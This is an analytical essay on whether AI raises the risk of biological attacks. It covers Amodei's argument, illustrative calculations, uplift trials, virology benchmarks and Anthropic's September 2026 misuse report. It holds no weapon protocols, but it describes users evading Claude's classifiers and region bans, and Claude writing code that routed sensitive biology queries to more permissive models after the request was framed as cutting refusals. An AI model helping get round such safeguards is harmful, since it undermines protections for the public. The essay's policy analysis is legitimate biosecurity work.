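- People with the ability rarely have the motive, and people with the motive rarely have the ability.
- AI could give the ability to people who already have the motive.
- There are enough such people that one of them will eventually use it.

Amodei suggested that anyone now able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. He named rare exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely uncommon. This is good evidence that skilled people hardly ever want to carry out such an attack, but it doesn't show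 what unskilled people would do if they had the skill.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict Amodei's claim that capable people are less likely than others to want to carry out attacks. He replied in a footnote that if an attack is difficult, those who succeed will be capable people even if his claim is true. This logic is sound, but it also means that the education of successful attackers can't confirm his claim, since they would be about as well educated if ability and motive were unrelated.

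The executives also assume that a lack of knowledge is what has stopped people from obtaining biological weapons. The signatories of the June letter wrote of "knowledge barriers which have historically prevented bad actors from obtaining biological weapons", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI, Anthropic & Microsoft CEOs Call for Stricter Laws Against AI Biothreats*. Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it very hard to say whether knowledge is the real barrier. If the real barrier is something else, spreading knowledge will change less than the signatories fear.

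### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple multiplication shows how much depends on each premise:

expected attacks per year = people with the motive × share of them able to act × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose that 10,000 people in the world would carry out a biological attack in a given year if they could. One in 100 of them, or 100 people, knows enough to try. One in 100 of those, or one person, also has the necessary laboratory skill and can get the materials and equipment. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, there will be 0.01 successful attacks a year on average, or one a century. Every number here and in the table is invented.

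| Case | People with the motive | Share able to act | Chance of success | Average rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | One a century |
| AI triples the chance of success | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 100 | One in 33 years |
| AI gives everyone the knowledge | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | One a year |
| The same, but newcomers can rarely get the rest | 10,000 | About 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 | One in 50 years |
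| AI gives everyone the knowledge, but few choose biology | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | One a century |

Tripling any of the three factors triples the number of attacks, but AI could raise some factors further than others. Attacks would stay rare if people who could already act got a gain like the doubling or tripling that Amodei reported from Anthropic's measurements. The share of motivated people who are able to act could grow much more, because nearly all of them start out without the knowledge. AI would have to raise this share to separate ability from motive in the way Amodei fears.

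The hundredfold increase in the third row depends on the generous assumption that people without the knowledge are as likely as the experts to have everything else they need. A loner with no training in biology probably has no laboratory or experienced colleagues either. In the fourth row, one in 10,000 of the newly informed people can get the rest of what they need, so AI only doubles the number of attacks.

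One objection is that materials and skill, rather than knowledge, are the real constraint. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that "biology is physical", because progress depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing. OpenAI was writing about defensive research, but attackers face physical constraints too. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher similarly argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but won't let them manufacture viruses without vital parts of the biology supply chain.

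Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) replies that the material barriers that used to provide a "passive" defence may be weaker, because synthetic DNA has become cheaper and laboratory kits and equipment have become more standard and easier to get. Both sides could be right, since a barrier can weaken for years and still stop most people. Whether the third row or the fourth is closer to the truth depends on how strong the barriers are now, which is an empirical question.

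### Would they choose biology?

Amodei himself raised what he called "the best objection", that people who could make a biological weapon might not want to. They might infect themselves, and they couldn't easily choose their victims. An epidemic also doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and most disturbed loners may lack the patience.

In the last row of the table, only 100 of the 10,000 would choose biology, and the average falls back to one attack a century even though AI has given all of them the knowledge. Without AI, those 100 would produce one attack in 10,000 years. If the objection is right, then, the danger is a hundred times smaller, but AI still multiplies it by a hundred.

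Amodei replied that some terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, are patient. The example fits his argument a little awkwardly, because a disciplined organisation can recruit people with the skills it lacks, as Aum Shinrikyo did, and so doesn't need AI to combine motive with ability. AI might still help such a group where its own experts fail, but that would mostly raise the group's chance of success, not the number of people able to carry out an attack.

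He also wrote that even if the motive is extremely rare, "it only has to materialize once". It's true that a single attack would be a catastrophe, but that doesn't make one likely. At an average of one attack a century, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is about 10%, and at one in 10,000 years it is about 0.1%.

The number of people with a motive to carry out a biological attack is probably the hardest factor to estimate, and no test of an AI model can measure it. Amodei noted that methods of murder go in and out of fashion. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, without any new technology to explain the change. If biological attacks followed the same pattern, the number of people with the motive might stay close to zero for decades and then jump after one well-publicised case.

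### Attack and defence

A contagious agent spreads by itself, but defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for very large numbers of people. Amodei thought that unless the response was extremely fast, most of the damage would happen before it, so defence would have to rely mainly on preventing attacks. According to Axios, AI leaders privately fear a pathogen for a similar reason, as they believe someone could make one before governments and industry have perfected ways to detect and stop it.

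The economics writer Noah Smith makes this point in his newsletter, Noahpinion, by comparing the human body to computer code. Both have weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, but people don't understand the body well enough, and can't alter it easily enough, to make it secure. A software company can repair a flaw by sending an update to millions of machines, but no one can update millions of immune systems that way.

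The difference between biology and software is one of degree. Amodei claimed only that there is "at least some hope" of defence keeping up with attack in cybersecurity, if people invest properly in defence. He added in a footnote that if one country had the most powerful AI, others might be unable to protect their computers at all.

AI can also help defend against disease. OpenAI wants to use it to spot outbreaks earlier, develop vaccines and treatments faster, and improve masks and air cleaning. Vaccines have been developed quickly before. Coller recalls in *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats* that in 2020 scientists designed a candidate COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and the United States had doses by the end of the year.

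But that history partly supports Amodei. The design took days, and the stages after it took most of the year. If AI mainly speeds up design, it will help least with the slowest stages, such as manufacturing. Physical constraints may therefore hold back defenders more than attackers, since an attacker needs to succeed in one place and defenders have to reach whole populations.

The Group of Seven has endorsed a target of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a dangerous new pathogen. Coller fears that this would be too slow for an AI-designed pathogen, because the first sign of it might be patients who are already ill. Suppose infections double every week. They would grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days, but only about 140-fold in 50. Early growth like this makes late defences weak, but it also makes each week saved extremely valuable. So defence is still worth pursuing despite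 the asymmetry, and Amodei also wants more investment in it.

Some defences, such as clean air and good masks, don't depend on the body and can reduce the spread of an airborne agent before anyone has identified it. Smith himself recommends sterilising indoor air. Amodei accepts that new technology could one day shift the advantage to defence. Much of the disagreement over whether it will is about how unfamiliar an AI-designed pathogen would be. The researcher in War on the Rocks thinks AI cannot invent a virus from nothing, and so considers the ability to counter known viruses the most important protection. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks vaccines would fail against an attacker who could produce very many new variants, though he says the AI models this would require don't exist yet.

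### A harm that a company can test for

A company can only set a limit on a danger if it can tell when a model is getting close to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, lists five conditions that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it closely:

- There is a plausible route from the AI's capability to the harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
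- The harm would be severe.
- People could not do the same thing with the tools of about 2021.
- The damage would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI judged that biological and chemical weapons meet these conditions, and it set two capability thresholds for them. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives someone with a basic technical background in the subject meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI says it will not release such a model without sufficient safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human intervention. In that case OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

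The conditions help explain why biological weapons come before other weapons, though they don't single out biology, since OpenAI also tracks hacking and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because a biological attack could be more severe, and it uses the biological results as a guide to both. It lists nuclear and radiological weapons only as a subject for further research, and mentions the difficulty of handling classified information.

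The weakest premise is that tests can measure whether a model would help someone carry out an attack. OpenAI describes its evaluations as "mature" in its account of these tracked risks, but a mature test of biological knowledge may still be a poor measure of that. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training, not because it had found that the model would. Transformer reports that when Anthropic released a later model, Opus 4.6, the company wrote that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

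A company could reasonably reply that it doesn't need a precise measurement to be careful. That is a judgement about whether it is worse to restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one. But then the threshold marks the point where the company becomes too uncertain to continue without safeguards, rather than a known level of danger.

Requiring a test also favours dangers that are easy to test for. It is hard to imagine a similar pre-release test for the concentration of power that Altman warns about. Biology's place on OpenAI's list is evidence that the company takes the risk seriously, but a danger's absence from the list doesn't show that OpenAI considers it smaller than the biological risk.

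Altman also told Axios in April that the world was not far from having extremely capable open-weight models that are good at biology, and that companies alone could not ensure safety, according to Haqqin.az's *Биологическая угроза* (2026). At an OpenAI town hall, he reportedly said that restricting access and using classifiers wasn't "going to work for much longer". That quotation comes from Stellar Moments, a little-known website, but it is consistent with what he told Axios. A company's restrictions protect the public only while attackers cannot get an equally capable model without them. In the calculation above, a single unrestricted model could increase the share of people able to act, however careful the other developers were.

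### How small a chance is worth acting on?

Better evidence could settle many of these disagreements, but not how much risk people should accept. Anthropic places AI-assisted biological attacks "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and acknowledges that its staff debate how large the risk is. Amodei concedes that such dangers "might seem unlikely" but thinks their possible scale justifies treating them as a leading risk of AI. OpenAI had to choose a threshold for severe harm, and set it at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

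In the invented example, an attack that killed a million people would cause an average of 10,000 deaths a year if it happened once a century, and 100 if it happened once every 10,000 years. By this measure, a million deaths in one epidemic are no worse than a million spread over a century. Many people would consider the epidemic worse, since it could also overwhelm hospitals and governments, and they would give up more to prevent it.

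Guarding against biological attacks means refusing some legitimate requests from scientists, and it could do much more harm than that. Amodei warned that overreacting to AI-driven terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state". People who agreed on every number in the table could still disagree about how much monitoring of laboratories, DNA orders and private conversations with chatbots would be justified to lower those numbers.

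## How much do AI models help people with dangerous biology?

The executives' argument depends mainly on how much AI increases the share of motivated people who can carry out an attack. Nobody can measure that share directly, so researchers test whether AI helps people answer hard biology questions, write attack plans or do harmless laboratory work. AI has helped a great deal with the questions, but the results on planning are mixed. In the only large laboratory trial so far, beginners with chatbots completed the core tasks no more often than beginners with just the internet.

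### Attack plans

The study that Amodei described to the Senate in 2023 is the hardest to judge, because Anthropic never published the questions its biosecurity experts asked, the models' answers or how the experts scored them. Amodei said that some of the necessary knowledge was missing from Google and textbooks, so somebody had presumably compared the chatbots with ordinary sources, but outsiders can't check how.

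Chan and colleagues recount that in a classroom exercise at MIT the same year, chatbots needed less than an hour to suggest possible pandemic pathogens and ways of acquiring them. Gupta and colleagues point out that the exercise had no comparison group using a search engine, so the students might have got just as far with one.

In early 2024, RAND and OpenAI published studies with a proper baseline. RAND had 15 teams play attackers. Some planned a biological attack using only the internet, and the others also had a chatbot. The two sets of plans differed little in viability. Gupta and colleagues give a p-value of 0.64, which means that if the chatbots had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

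OpenAI's study had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students with some university biology. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

Both studies were somewhat reassuring about the chatbots of 2023, but trials of this size can easily miss a moderate effect. RAND's teams also used the public versions of the chatbots, which refused some requests, so the teams' plans partly reflected the safeguards.

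Anthropic got a different result in a planning trial of Claude Opus 4, which it released in 2025. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the trial showed "notable uplift" in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) The paper adds that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants, and that such trials usually tested one model at a time, although a real attacker could use several.

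Amodei's claim that models might make someone two or three times as likely to succeed probably comes from trials like this one, in which case "succeed" meant scoring well on a written plan.

Amazon's researchers tried to make such trials stricter. In a 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues, non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and specialists graded them without knowing who had used the AI model. Some participants had the model from the start. Others wrote a plan with a search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second, so the researchers could measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. The researchers confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons.

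In the other fields, the specialists sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. But an AI model can explain something as well as a good teacher and still add little if the same explanation is already on the internet.

People who already know biology may gain more. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 on their plans with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. The graders did not consider any of the plans fully workable. Amodei's warnings, however, are mostly about people who are not experts.

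### What it means to outperform a virologist

The best-known evidence for the June letter's claim that AI systems outperform virologists is the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a non-profit, developed the test, which has 322 questions about laboratory problems and how to solve them. Three dozen leading experts answered parts of it and averaged 22%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The best model in the original study scored 43.8%, and Zhang and colleagues report that it did better than 94% of the experts.

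The experts did badly even though the questions were in their own fields. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look up anything they liked, as long as they didn't consult an AI model or a colleague.

The scoring partly explains the size of the gap between the model and the experts. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the correct ones. Suppose a question has six statements and someone judges each of them correctly 78% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or about 23%. At 87% accuracy, the chance is 0.87⁶, or about 43%. A model could therefore score almost twice as high as the experts by judging 87% of the statements correctly when they judge 78% correctly. The model did outperform the experts, but they know a good deal more than their score of 22% suggests.

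The test does measure a skill relevant to weapons. The Hindustan Times points out that working out why a delicate experiment failed, and how to fix it, is essential and can't be learned from a textbook alone. Some of this skill is the "weak" tacit knowledge that Sandbrink described, and a high score suggests that models have learned a fair amount of it.

But the person who wrote the question has already noticed that something went wrong and described it in the right technical terms. A beginner alone in a laboratory may not notice the problem, or may describe it so badly that the model answers a different question. The beginner also has to recognise good advice and carry it out by hand. The test also doesn't measure whether someone could obtain the materials.

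### Beginners answering expert questions

Zhang and colleagues tested how beginners perform when they use the models. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of difficult biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, using chatbots for one task and only the internet for the next, which let the researchers compare each person's work with and without chatbots. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Each typically did one long computing task, either with chatbots or without.

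The chatbots included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Average accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and about 17% with chatbots. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But 17% is only 3.4 times 5%, so their figure seems to be a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Even the low end of the interval is far above 1, which would mean no difference, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

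Beginners with chatbots did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken, but they often did worse than the chatbots did alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test they scored 28%, while the best model in the original study scored 43.8% by itself. Many beginners evidently did not use the models as well as they could have, perhaps because they asked poor questions or overruled good answers.

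A few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, and everyone knew whether they were in the chatbot condition. A bigger limitation is probably that the whole study took place on a computer. The study may also have hidden some uplift, because the researchers gave all participants the published paper containing the key method for a virology design task. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite the safeguards.

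AI agents can now do some of this work themselves, rather than helping a beginner do it. SecureBio's ABC-Bench tests whether they can complete practical computing tasks involved in assembling viral DNA. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the best agents consistently matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented procedures. Chan and colleagues report that in three experiments, a laboratory robot assembled ordinary DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. These tests measure what the models can do, so how much the models would help a person can only be inferred.

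### Eight weeks in the laboratory

In the Los Alamos pilot study of ten volunteers, the chatbot group had two more successes on the first attempt than the internet group, and most of the difference arose on the second of the three days. If the chatbot made no difference, about a quarter of such trials would still show a gap at least that large in its favour. The gap narrowed when people tried again. Romero-Severson and colleagues report a final count of four successes out of five in the chatbot group and three out of five in the internet group, although the successes they describe in the internet group add up to only two.

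They concluded that researchers should stop seeking statistical significance in this kind of study and concentrate on observing a few people closely. Active Site, another non-profit group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial instead. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use chatbots as well. The second group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the researchers had arranged to run without safety classifiers.

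The trial's participants had at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. But about half had a background in a biological science, so the group was newer to laboratory work than to biology.

Staff gave the participants five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They told the participants what to achieve but not how, and the participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The people who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

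The last column of the table gives the probability of a result at least this favourable to the chatbots if they had made no difference.

| Result | With chatbots | Internet only | Ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

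Hong and colleagues chose the first row as their main measure before the trial began, and on that measure the chatbots gave no detectable help. The last row looks more impressive, but it leaves out everyone who missed more than four sessions, and those people may differ from the ones who kept coming. With several tasks to compare, one promising result could also occur by chance.

However, other results suggested that the chatbots helped. People who had them succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The chatbots seem to have helped people get started and make more progress, but not to have helped more of them finish within eight weeks.

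### Why the trial allows both no effect and a real one

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result, because only nine people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

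After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chatbots make a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. On the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62.

Suppose that 20 in 100 beginners would complete some task with the internet alone. With chatbots, the estimated ratio of 1.4 would mean 28 successes, and the ends of the interval, 0.74 and 2.62, would mean about 15 and 52. The interval includes both no effect (a ratio of 1) and a doubling of successes (a ratio of 2), so the trial can't settle which is right. The statistical model gives a probability of about 85% that chatbots provide some benefit (a ratio above 1). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was similar, at 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

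The trial therefore doesn't prove that chatbots don't help. The estimate that they make people 1.4 times as likely to succeed is misleading without its interval, especially since the researchers chose this analysis after the event. The trial is most informative about very large effects, since its results are hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase in success at a typical task. In Amodei's "two or three times", two is below the interval's upper limit and three is above it, although he may not have meant laboratory tasks.

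Even a precise estimate would cover only part of a real attack. The researchers provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, and they simplified the work with DNA. Participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. A real attacker would probably find the whole process harder, with or without AI. AI could help more or less with the parts the trial left out than with the tasks it tested.

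### Wrong advice

The beginners likely did poorly because they lacked manual skill or because the chatbots misled them. Better chatbots might help a lot if misleading answers were the problem, but might not help much if the problem was manual skill.

Hong and colleagues found signs of the second problem in the chat records. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, the task where the chatbots seem to have helped most. For assembling DNA, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with chatbots submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

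SecureBio and RAND later went through the transcripts in more detail. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported that the models had often given wrong advice, and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the participants back. They also found that the advice had become more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way of joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right.

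This weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, that the need for practical skill will protect us however good the models become. But Rodriguez and colleagues compared advice, and nobody knows how many participants would have finished if the advice had been right. Some would have failed at the next difficult step.

Manual skill may also be a lower barrier than people assume. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard, because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Still, about 19 in 20 participants in Hong and colleagues' study failed to complete the three core tasks, despite having roughly forty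 weekdays in a fully equipped laboratory.

Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. For someone who has never handled living cells, watching a person do it may be better than reading a description. Between the second and eighth weeks, the chatbot group lost some faith in the models, while the group without them became more convinced that they were missing something useful.

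How much participants used the chatbots did not predict whether they succeeded at growing cells. Four in ten never showed the chatbots a photograph, although all three companies' models could interpret images. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models, so the trial may understate how much the models can help. The researchers warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

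### AI-designed viruses

All of these trials tested general chatbots, mostly with beginners. The evidence on biological design tools comes instead from experts showing what the tools can produce. No trial seems to have compared scientists who had a design tool with scientists who did not.

The best-known example involves bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used two AI models, Evo and Evo 2, to generate complete genomes based on one small, well-studied phage. The models learn patterns from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns from text. The scientists tested designs in the laboratory and sixteen worked. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that these phages infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria.

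Designing a whole genome is much harder than designing a single protein, because all the genes have to work together. The experiment showed that AI can design a whole genome, at least for a very small virus. Chan and colleagues consider this an important step from designing components to designing complete biological systems.

Designing these phages is still a long way from designing a weapon. They attack bacteria, not people. The scientists started from a virus that biologists understand unusually well, and the new genomes stay close to known ones, according to later work that Chan and colleagues describe. They also report that longer sequences from Evo 2 lack some of the large-scale organisation of natural genomes. Besides reproducing in a dish, a dangerous human virus would have to infect people, make them ill and spread between them. The phage experiment doesn't show that a model can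 design a virus that does all of this.

The experiment also did not measure how much AI helps novices, because experts chose the starting virus, made the DNA and ran the tests. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability, so leaving data out is not a dependable safeguard by itself.

Design tools may be harder to control than chatbots because many are openly available. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and closely examined 57 of the most advanced. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. Anyone with the necessary expertise can use these open-source tools without the developer's permission.

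Beginners usually lack that expertise, but a chatbot might supply some of it. In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could take the first steps in using such tools, which could lower the skill a person needs. They recommended further tests of whether agents can design something with the tools. Another RAND team has tested agents on designing DNA for benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The models could design functional sequences, according to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis*, a 2026 commentary on that work. Nobody has published a trial of whether a beginner can use a chatbot and a design tool to produce a working organism.

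### The trials are older than the models

By November 2026, most of the models in the trials by Hong and Zhang were about a year and a half old. ChatGPT o1, which the Los Alamos volunteers used, was nearly two years old, and GPT-4, the model in OpenAI's first study, was more than three and a half years old. Participants in Hong's trial had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days.

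Models have improved since then on everything that researchers can test without a laboratory. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the latest models listed by the Hindustan Times scored between 55% and 61% without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists. The UK government's AI testing institute reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. According to an analysis described by Chan and colleagues, current models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus from synthetic DNA.

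There is less evidence about practical laboratory work. In one OpenAI experiment, a model proposed changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA, and some of the changes improved it. But OpenAI noted that the improvements were specific to its set-up and that human scientists still had to run the experiments.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which AI agents have to interpret raw results such as ambiguous images. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to the newer GPT-6 Astra and discusses where models still fall short. Interpreting a failed experiment is the kind of help that participants in Hong's trial needed. But no beginners took part in the new test, so it can't show how much they would benefit from that help.

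No published laboratory trial seems to have repeated Hong's experiment with the models of 2026, partly because of the effort involved. Hong's trial occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models and whose staff helped with the trial. METR considers the shortage of people who can run such a study a bigger obstacle than the cost, and thinks the next one could be quicker. Any trial that takes over a year to prepare and publish will describe models that people have stopped using.

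The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI companies set up, helped fund Hong's trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the main result did little to help anyone who wanted to make the models look powerful or dangerous.

### Was the 2023 forecast right?

Amodei told the Senate in writing that AI without guardrails might fill in all the missing pieces of knowledge within two to three years, meaning between about July 2025 and July 2026.

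Hong's trial is a reasonable test of the early date because it happened to take place at the start of that period, with classifiers switched off. The models of summer 2025 could not reliably fill in the missing pieces. They gave beginners wrong advice about a central part of the work, even though the task was simplified and used a harmless virus. Amodei's spoken remark that there was "maybe even some chance of 2024" looks even less accurate, since studies by RAND and OpenAI early that year had found that AI made little difference, although they tested models from 2023.

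The later date fits the evidence better. By mid-2026, models were answering difficult virology questions about as well as teams of specialists, and they could avoid some of the mistakes that had misled Hong's participants. If the forecast was only about knowledge, as its wording suggests, it was roughly right, though it came true towards the end of the period, if at all. Nobody has publicly tested a model on every step of making a real weapon, so the word "all" in the forecast remains unproven.

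Amodei also concluded from the forecast that far more people would become able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. No published experiment supports that yet. The best trial found no increase in the share of beginners who could complete the core laboratory tasks, and it didn't require them to find a laboratory or buy materials. The models it tested are now too old to settle the question for the models of late 2026.

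He spoke of "a substantial risk", so no single outcome could have proved him wrong. He deserves credit for seeing in 2023, when chatbots were still unreliable at biology, how quickly their knowledge would grow, but the early end of his range counts against him. No trial with current models has yet tested whether that knowledge enables a beginner to make a biological weapon.

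## What did Anthropic's September 2026 report on biological misuse show?

Besides trials that measure what a model could do for someone, AI companies can look at what people actually ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The rest of its 154 pages cover hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and other misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence about biology before.

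Anthropic said it published the report because tests show what a model can do but can't show that anyone would use it to develop a weapon. It offered the five cases as the real-world evidence that tests lack. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reversed Anthropic's point by applying the remark about tests to the cases.

### The five cases

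Anthropic did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries. It wrote that they were working scientists and that it was not claiming they intended harm.

| Subject | Who seems to have been asking | Help requested | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Civilian researchers planning work at a military institute | Drafting a grant application, later editing research documents | Blocked the application, banned the accounts, told other AI companies and governments |
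| Bird flu | A researcher in a credible institutional setting | Planning studies, analysing data, writing up | Blocked such work on its stronger models, banned the user |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox | A customer of a reseller, writing for a state-associated laboratory | Drafting a whole grant application | Let the request through, later banned the account |
| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Cataloguing toxins and designing new ones by computer | Let most of the work through, banned the account |
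| Other toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Redesigning toxins by computer, writing progress reports | Let most of the work through, banned the user |

The report's most detailed case involves chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. In May 2026 somebody asked Claude to help write an application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request, but the company still investigated because of the subject and because a military institute was involved. It traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models.

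Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developers then routed sensitive biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developers presented it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only older or weaker models. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and the uplift limited. It credited its classifiers with keeping the researcher on those models, though it didn't describe any attempt to use a stronger one.

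In the other three cases, the classifiers mostly did not intervene. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were experts doing work with a plausible medical use. The orthopoxvirus application proposed weakening a virus, and one of the toxin projects was a search for painkillers and antidepressants. Anthropic banned the users in the two toxin cases, formally for evading its ban on their region rather than for their research.

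### What Anthropic inferred about state laboratories

Anthropic concluded that "significant dual-use research efforts are associated with state actors of concern", and that these actors routinely evade its controls to use Claude. It based this mainly on what the users revealed. The chikungunya application included the planned location of the work, and the toxin researchers described their state funding. For the venom project, Anthropic also used international assessments that had raised concerns about the same class of toxins in the same place.

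This is fairly good evidence that state-funded scientists in restricted countries use Claude for sensitive biology, but much weaker evidence of a weapons programme. States pay for most kinds of science, and military laboratories, such as the US Army's, also work on defence against disease.

The users' secrecy is hard to interpret too. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so a scientist there who wanted help with a cancer drug would also have to hide where they were. The researcher in the fifth case did something more suspicious, telling Claude to keep the identity of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. That had nothing to do with gaining access to Claude, but a scientist might hide such details from the reports' readers either to protect a discovery or to conceal a weapon.

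Anthropic gave a historical reason for suspecting work that looks innocent. The Soviet Union's secret programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. So a scientist may describe a project honestly without knowing what the state wants it for. But by this argument, almost no evidence could count against the suspicion, because a harmless project and a well-hidden weapons project would look the same to Anthropic.

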